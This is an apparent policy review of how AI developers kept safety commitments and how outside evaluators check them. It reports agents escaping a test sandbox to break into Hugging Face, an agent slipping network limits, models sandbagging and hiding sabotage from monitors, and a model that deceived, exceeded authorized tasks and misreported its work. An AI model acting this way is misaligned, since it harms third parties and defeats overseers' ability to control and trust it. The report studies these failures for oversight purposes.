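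OpenAI accepted the rating even though the threshold refers to "many" systems and the tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. A company trying to avoid the rating could have argued that this evidence fell short.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on development. The April 2025 edition of its framework required the company to halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. But it attributed the pause to the July break-in, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule stopped any additional work.

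The safeguards for release covered misuse and unauthorized actions by the model. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid having the account shut down.

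To limit unauthorized actions, OpenAI trained Astra to respect restrictions and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop its work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI considered the trend serious but released the model, partly because these failures had appeared mainly when testers asked for them.

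Outside testing made the improvement in Astra's behavior look less certain. OpenAI had built traps that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attacked in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in a simulation. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent for a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off and 6.3 percent for Sol. The tests differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a perfect score on OpenAI's traps is not enough to establish that Astra stays within its limits.

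The restrictions on release applied mostly to Astra's cyber abilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access on September 3 and that other paying customers were to follow, except those on the cheapest plan. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. For other uses, OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

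### The pauses after the Hugging Face intrusion

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after escaping from a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

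Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced it to its agents four days later. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was then using for customers would have prevented the attack. If that is right, its own experiment lacked those protections. A threshold that requires safeguards only at release would not have helped.

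OpenAI used its two-week pause to isolate its training systems better, restrict their network access and expand monitoring. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the main one on August 28. Some smaller experiments were still paused when it published its account on September 1.

A second incident, on September 20, led to a broader halt. An agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. The company then suspended other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had more safeguards. By mid-November, it had resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's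 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Both pauses came after a model had done something its developer had tried to prevent, and neither was triggered by a capability threshold. An incident is much harder to dispute than a forecast of danger, and the July incident had a victim who could speak publicly. But waiting for incidents works only while they are small enough to recover from. Thresholds are supposed to make developers act before any damage is done.

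OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a broader rule at Astra's launch. The Straits Times reported him as saying that developers must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when their "confidence in safety is not sufficient". This rule would cover incidents and alarming test results as well as dangerous capabilities. But he did not specify how much confidence is enough, so whoever is in charge at the time would have to decide.

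### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2

OpenAI's most costly decision about a release was also not prompted by a threshold. On September 28, the company confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Dangerous cyber abilities alone would not have stopped the release, since OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level.

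*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

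Jain described a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that wouldn't give up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in that respect, but a more persistent model is also more likely to push past a restriction. A capability threshold would not catch this problem, because the model had no dangerous capabilities that its predecessor lacked and was only more likely to do things nobody had authorized.

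OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model shows that its internal tests can stop a launch. However, almost all public information about the decision comes from OpenAI, and the company had not announced a numerical standard beforehand that the model then failed to meet. OpenAI also gave up less than it would have by stopping work on the technology. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol also went on sale, judging by OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which bases the next version's prices on those of GPT-6.1 Sol.

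OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The company rated the new model "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology, and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, including wider monitoring, stronger containment during training and tighter limits on who could use the model with fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) justifies the release mainly by these safeguards and by a comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which did about as well on most alignment tests.

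That comparison shows that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves about as well as a model already on sale, but not how far OpenAI corrected the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its own work, and that fault may partly remain, since GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on a task. OpenAI also found that the new model's resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted its refusals to partly compensate.

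Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives OpenAI credit for reporting these problems but thinks equal scores mean the company is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some of them. Mowshowitz suspects the newer model also held back on biology tests. OpenAI's "High"-level tests showed a slight decline, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Holding back would be a serious problem for OpenAI's biological rating, but the evidence is indirect, and differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results.

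GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that it rated "High" in AI self-improvement. One danger at this level is that a model could corrupt the research used to build later models, for example by altering test results or misleading researchers about an experiment. OpenAI had used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it, so some of that risk began before the public announcement.

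### Late and missing safety documents

Outsiders usually learn about a threshold crossing from the model's system card, which Google calls a model card. If the card is late, people start using the model before outsiders can check which thresholds the developer considered.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case. The company made the model available on March 25, 2025 but published no model card until mid-April, arguing that documentation could wait because the first version was experimental. Google disclosed in a later card that the model had reached an early warning for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability threshold, and it planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. That was a sensible response to an early warning, but the public learned of the warning only after the model was in use.

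In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google said it had kept them. The commitments asked companies to be transparent about their safety work but set no deadline for publishing a model card, so each side could defend its interpretation.

In April 2025, OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and therefore needed no system card of its own. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it. xAI published one in August. When a system card is missing, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the developer skipped the tests.

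A developer could easily prevent these disputes by promising to publish its threshold decisions on the day any customer gets access, whatever it calls the release. OpenAI came close to this with Astra. It announced the "Critical" rating two days before the launch and published the system card on launch day.

### Scoring the companies

Case studies tend to focus on the largest developers and the most controversial decisions, so researchers have also tried to score many companies against the same criteria.

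In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined sixteen companies that had signed up to eight commitments from 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. The researchers scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent.

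The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. The eleven probably had some protection but had disclosed nothing that earned credit. Public evidence alone can't show whether such a company broke its promise or kept it without saying so. The researchers recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

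For the December 2025 edition of its broader AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

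The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so its choice of indicators deserves a close look, although its staff did not assign the grades. The index also measures more than kept promises, so a company that promised little and did all of it could still get a D, and might score lower than one that broke an ambitious promise but had good practices in other areas. The grades are useful for comparing companies' overall approach to safety, but they don't measure how often companies keep their commitments.

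The table above is not enough to calculate a reliable rate for capability thresholds, either. It contains only eight cases from three developers, and the developers decided whether and when to announce most of them. A crossing that a developer missed or hid would not appear in the table.

### What would have happened without the promises

Even a complete record of compliance would not show how much the promises mattered. A developer that added safeguards might have added them anyway, to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers or protect the public. The companies that made detailed promises probably already cared most about safety, so comparing them with the others would exaggerate the effect of the promises.

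Models with strong cyber abilities show how hard it is to separate these causes. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each kept their most capable cyber configurations from general release and offered them to vetted users. OpenAI did so under a framework with a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, while Anthropic did much the same under a policy with no threshold for cyberattacks. This suggests that OpenAI might have restricted Astra even without the threshold, perhaps because no company wants its product used in a major attack.

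OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the "Critical" level within weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion, and it was strengthening its safeguards for both reasons. The intrusion might have caused the same delay without any framework. The framework may also have made the delay easier to accept, because OpenAI had already agreed that such a model would need stronger protection.

The case that a written policy affected the developer's decision is stronger for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was the first company to apply these protections, and it did so without an incident to respond to or proof that the model was dangerous. It followed its policy, which specified what to do when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But the people who wrote the policy also ran the company, and they might have made the same choice without it.

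Promises can also have effects that don't appear in the record. A developer might cancel a training run because it expects the model to cross a threshold, or train a weaker model to avoid needing safeguards, and the record would then understate what the promises achieved. A developer might also interpret a test generously to avoid admitting that a model crossed a threshold, which would make the record look better than it should.

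A developer could provide better evidence if, before testing a model for dangerous capabilities, it gave an outside evaluator its intended launch date and the safeguards it would use if no threshold applied. Comparing that plan with the eventual release would show how much the test results changed what the developer did. The comparison would still be imperfect, because staff who expect the model to reach a threshold would probably include some of the required safeguards in the original plan.

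## Who checks a developer's claims, and on what terms?

An evaluator can compare a developer's plans with its eventual release only if the developer discloses both, and most evaluators have seen far less. For years, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model over the internet. In 2025 and 2026, METR and a few other groups also began to read confidential risk reports and to work inside the companies. Deeper access lets an evaluator verify more, but developers mostly grant it voluntarily, so they have the most say over its terms.

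### Testing a model from outside

In the simplest arrangement, a developer lets an evaluator use a model before release through an interface like the one customers get. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities including working alone for long periods, deceiving its overseers, planning laboratory work and carrying out cyberattacks. These groups use their own methods, but the developer decides which version they get and for how long. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. SecureBio later had only a few days with Astra.

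Testers who use a model through an interface can check claims about its capabilities if their elicitation is good enough. They can also check the safeguards that act on customers' requests, especially if the developer supplies a second version of the model without them. But they can't learn through the interface who can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the alarms from internal monitors, or why the developer decided to launch.

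Government institutes test models in much the same way. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, among others, and that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates. (Both institutes have since been renamed, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.) A government can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons, which private evaluators lack. It may also get unusual versions of a model. The UK institute, for example, tested a version of Astra without cyber classifiers. But like private testers, an institute with access only to the model can check its capabilities and some of its safeguards, and can't see the developer's decisions.

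### Why the final model is too little and too late

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) argues that many risks now depend on how developers use their models internally. An AI agent that writes code for its developer may have passwords, computing power and access to systems that no customer's agent has. The damage it could do depends on those permissions and on whether anyone is watching, and an evaluator can't test either by sending questions to the model. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for outsiders to attack, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that the replica matched them.

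Training can also remove the evidence. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. Someone who sees only the finished model can't tell when such a change happened or what caused it. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, has pointed out that a model's scheming may increase during training and then disappear from view because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. The final tests would then find nothing. Standard tests can also miss a serious problem that is still present. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

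Testing a model just before release also comes too late to prevent harm it causes earlier. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, and a developer that doesn't plan to sell a model may never submit it to outside testers. If evaluators find a problem in the last week before a launch, the developer has already paid for the training and announced its plans to customers.

Evaluators can do some of this work without being in the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer evaluators intermediate versions of a model through the same kind of interface, so that they can test these versions while training continues. Apollo Research's list of publications, *Scheming research*, includes a call for third-party assessments of training runs.

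METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed the problem of timing in another way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and it designed the exercise to repeat at intervals that don't depend on model launches. However, METR relied on the companies for much of the information and needed their approval to disclose any that wasn't public.

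### Reviewing the developer's own argument

In an external review, the developer explains in a risk report why it considers its models safe enough, and an outsider judges whether the evidence supports that. For its first such review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report, then obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on evidence from an earlier review, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a report.

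Reviewing a developer's report reveals more about the developer's decision than testing the model does, because the developer has to explain in it why the company went ahead. It is a weaker check on safeguards. The reviewer may read that a monitor catches most attempts at sabotage, but doesn't get to test that claim by attacking the monitor. The developer also selects the evidence. A good reviewer will notice a gap in the argument, but may have no way to learn of an incident that the report leaves out.

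A developer could also change its report after the reviewer has approved it. When Anthropic was about to revise its February 2026 report, METR reviewed the expected changes and promised to publish another review if the final version differed in a way that affected METR's opinions.

### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator can attack internal safeguards directly, ask the people who run them how they work, and compare the answers with the company's records. Of the four arrangements, only this one could let an outsider verify all three things they might want to check: the capability, the safeguards and the decision. Whether it does depends on the agreement with the developer, and the early agreements were narrow.

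In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between July 21 and August 11. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

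METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much an evaluator can depend on the developer. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received more complete transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved.

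OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. OpenAI could therefore influence the report without a veto, because it had been free not to invite anyone.

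### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle in advance: what to examine, how to gather evidence, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms apply, how much to publish, and whom to tell about a serious problem.

Evaluators would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models during training and use. They should draw on systems, staff and documents, since each can expose errors in the others. For example, an engineer may know of an exception to a written policy that every agent is monitored, and a test may show how large that exception is. The developer should grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator.

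Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to have a continuous presence at the developer rather than make a fixed-length visit. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the deadline discourages evaluators from pursuing unexpected results, and their findings go out of date as the developer changes its systems. Evaluators who stay for years may become too close to the people they assess, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

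If evaluators can't stay continuously, the timing of their visits matters. A developer that chooses the dates can invite them when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. Food and nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits to avoid both problems, but these are difficult in a company where each visitor needs vetting and supervision. The parties can also agree that certain events, such as a large increase in capability, will trigger a review. The evaluators would then depend on the developer to tell them when such an event occurs.

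The contract should cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and protection from lawsuits over good-faith testing. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text, and the developer could make only narrow redactions. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then hear mostly about the evaluations that went well.

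Serious findings should go to a senior employee who is accountable for the response, and then to the board or another oversight body if the concern is particularly serious or remains unresolved. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body, although they accept that this could discourage companies from volunteering. The route matters most when time is short. If an evaluator learns two days before a model's release that it can switch off its own monitor, a quarterly report would come too late.

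### Promises, conditions and negotiations

The two leading companies set themselves a high standard in September 2026. Amodei promised evaluators ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Evaluators would control what they published about their key findings, and Anthropic could redact only specified kinds of sensitive information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access", and his company said assessors should have editorial independence.

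Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set five conditions:

- The developer doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and doesn't make any payment depend on its findings.
- Each developer hosts several organizations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree.
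- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to a time-limited redaction process, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter.
- The developer doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding is secure even if they report some.
- Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, except where this would expose sensitive data belonging to customers or other third parties.

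The negotiations that followed were harder than the promises suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. How a company trains its models, for instance, is commercially valuable and may explain why a model deceives people.

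Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which an evaluator needed the developer's consent to publish confidential information. One Reuters source said that by October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

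### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. The table compares the terms. Its information on Anthropic comes from coverage of the announcement by the French technology site Clubic and in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Its information on OpenAI comes from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

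| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people from METR | Six people from Apollo; no figures reported for the others |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo; METR's work begins with a single training run |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: four claims about subversion. METR: misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitors. Transluce: gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire: the internal workings of models during training |
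| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in general, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to a critic; Apollo also needs OpenAI's involvement for substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Redaction rights | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavorable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
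| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports from Apollo, with a restriction on what it learns from employees; Goodfire will publish findings but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Escalation | No formal route reported | No formal route reported |

Anthropic gives these terms only to METR, the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to the same redactions as METR. Anthropic gives new partners less access until they have shown they can do the work and keep secrets. That is reasonable for security, but it means an evaluator has to satisfy Anthropic before it can publish freely.

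The exclusion of model architecture could become important because evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning, and a new design might let a model reason in a form people can't read. METR would need to know about such a change to judge whether monitoring still worked. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

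Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't make its examiners leave.

### Does OpenAI's program meet its promise?

Critics of OpenAI's program focus on assessors' access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews valuable because staff can point out what evaluators have missed. If an employee who isn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee is unlikely to raise a concern that way.

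OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can use what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. The rule has a legitimate use, since engineers can be mistaken. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim and Apollo has no independent evidence, Apollo can say only that the company declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers won't learn what the engineer said.

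OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not pre-approved and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

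The critics seem right that this is less than Altman promised. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman himself promised "employee-like access" and Anthropic had already given METR something closer to it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the program as part of its White House Accord commitments, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it requires independent evaluation but, as Reuters observed, doesn't specify how to conduct it.

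OpenAI's program hosts four organizations with different specialties, which brings the company closer than Anthropic to meeting the letter's condition on multiple viewpoints. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and can examine intermediate versions of the model and the records of its monitors. Mowshowitz is glad that the work is happening at all, and with credible partners. But neither company has announced a way for evaluators to take an urgent concern to its board, which the letter's signatories also asked for.

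### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assignment differs from a general inspection because it tests four specific claims about whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Naming the claims in advance, like agreeing on a threshold before a test, prevents OpenAI from deciding afterward that a bad result concerned something else. It also lets readers see which claims Apollo was unable to assess. The evidence needed depends on the claim. Checking the one about training, for instance, requires the training data and records of how OpenAI intervened, while checking the one about internal use requires logs of what the models did.

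The claim about monitors supports the one about internal use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's staff ran a million sessions with a model, which attempted subversion in 20 of them. If Apollo read 10,000 sessions chosen at random, it would have about an 82 percent chance of finding no attempt. Apollo therefore has to rely on monitors to pick out suspicious sessions, and a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed the reasoning behind an attempt.

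A list of claims also limits what evaluators look for. Apollo could confirm all four without assessing whether outsiders can steal the weights or whether OpenAI followed its own rules for a release. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have enough freedom to find problems nobody thought to list. METR's broader assignment at Anthropic is better suited to that, but readers will find it harder to tell what METR didn't examine.

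### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Formal terms matter less if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators. On October 1, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI.

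Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter in which the researchers gave their side to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He said the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, even though "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

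OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It said its investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Neither side has published enough for outsiders to decide who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation, particularly if the rule is unclear. Whatever happened, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can come up in a dismissal. The researchers feared that the company's account of their departure had already discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

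Clear written rules would reduce this problem. Anthropic has told its staff that, outside the excluded categories, they can share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An employee who does so has some protection if a manager later objects. OpenAI's list of approved contacts also clarifies who may speak, but it protects only the people on it.

### Grading how much an evaluation proves

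These arrangements differ so much that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently evaluated". The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), directed by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed grading them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

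Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system, with access similar to what developers already give many outside testers. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the developer's own statements. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty.

A grade would help readers because two evaluators can both report finding no problem after doing very different amounts of work. But a single number would hide a lot. For example, an audit could be thorough on biological weapons and ignore automated research. Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic, although continuous, falls short of level 4. METR works on Anthropic's computers, with tools and records that Anthropic supplies, and would struggle to detect a determined effort to mislead it.

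The amount of assurance needed depends on who is relying on it. A developer looking for weaknesses in its own monitors can learn a lot from one outsider in three weeks. A company deciding whether to match a rival's delay needs more assurance, because the rival would profit from cheating. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could check future agreements on pace, such as limits on computing power or on the use of AI to speed up AI development. To do this, the evaluators would need the company's records of training and internal use, and access to the staff who carry out the limits.

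## What have outside reviewers found?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In two, it agreed that the risk was low but found fault with Anthropic's argument. Alongside the last review, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That assessment matters because a doubling in the rate of AI progress could meet Anthropic's automated-research threshold.

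### Early reviews of sabotage risk

METR's first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, whether used by customers or its own staff. METR accepted the rating but disagreed with parts of the argument. Anthropic also argued that the rating would hold for future models within a specified scope, so METR was partly judging a prediction about models that did not exist yet.

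In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version, and METR also drew on its own measurement of the model's time horizon and its early results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026). METR had not made the time-horizon measurements for this review, but they informed its view of what Anthropic's recent models could do and how prone they were to cheating. Independent evidence of this kind decided the outcome of METR's next review.

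### A conclusion that the report did not establish

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

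METR could still agree because new evidence, none of it from Anthropic's report, had come in since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it.

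Anthropic relied heavily on evidence that readers couldn't see. METR lists internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. The survey drew the most detailed criticism.

One problem was the small sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 employees answer and all say the model could not do a researcher's job. By a standard calculation, as many as 18 percent of all staff could still think it could. The response options were also too coarse. For example, a yes-or-no question can't distinguish a model that saves a researcher an hour a week from one that nearly doubles a team's output. METR recommended a bigger sample, finer options and a different framing.

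Even a large and well-worded survey would be hard to interpret, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer. Anthropic's staff may know these tools better, but errors that large could hide a substantial speedup or create the impression of one.

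The summary of Anthropic's report also mistakenly counted one person's unanswered question as a negative response. In the invented example, counting 16 negative answers instead of 15 would lower the upper limit only from 18 to 17 percent. But the error favored Anthropic's conclusion, and someone who is unsure is more likely to skip a question. A reader who had only the published summary could not have noticed the error.

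The most important gap was in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could replace any researchers, which could contribute to the same danger. Anthropic's current threshold covers this case through its second condition, a doubling in the rate of progress.

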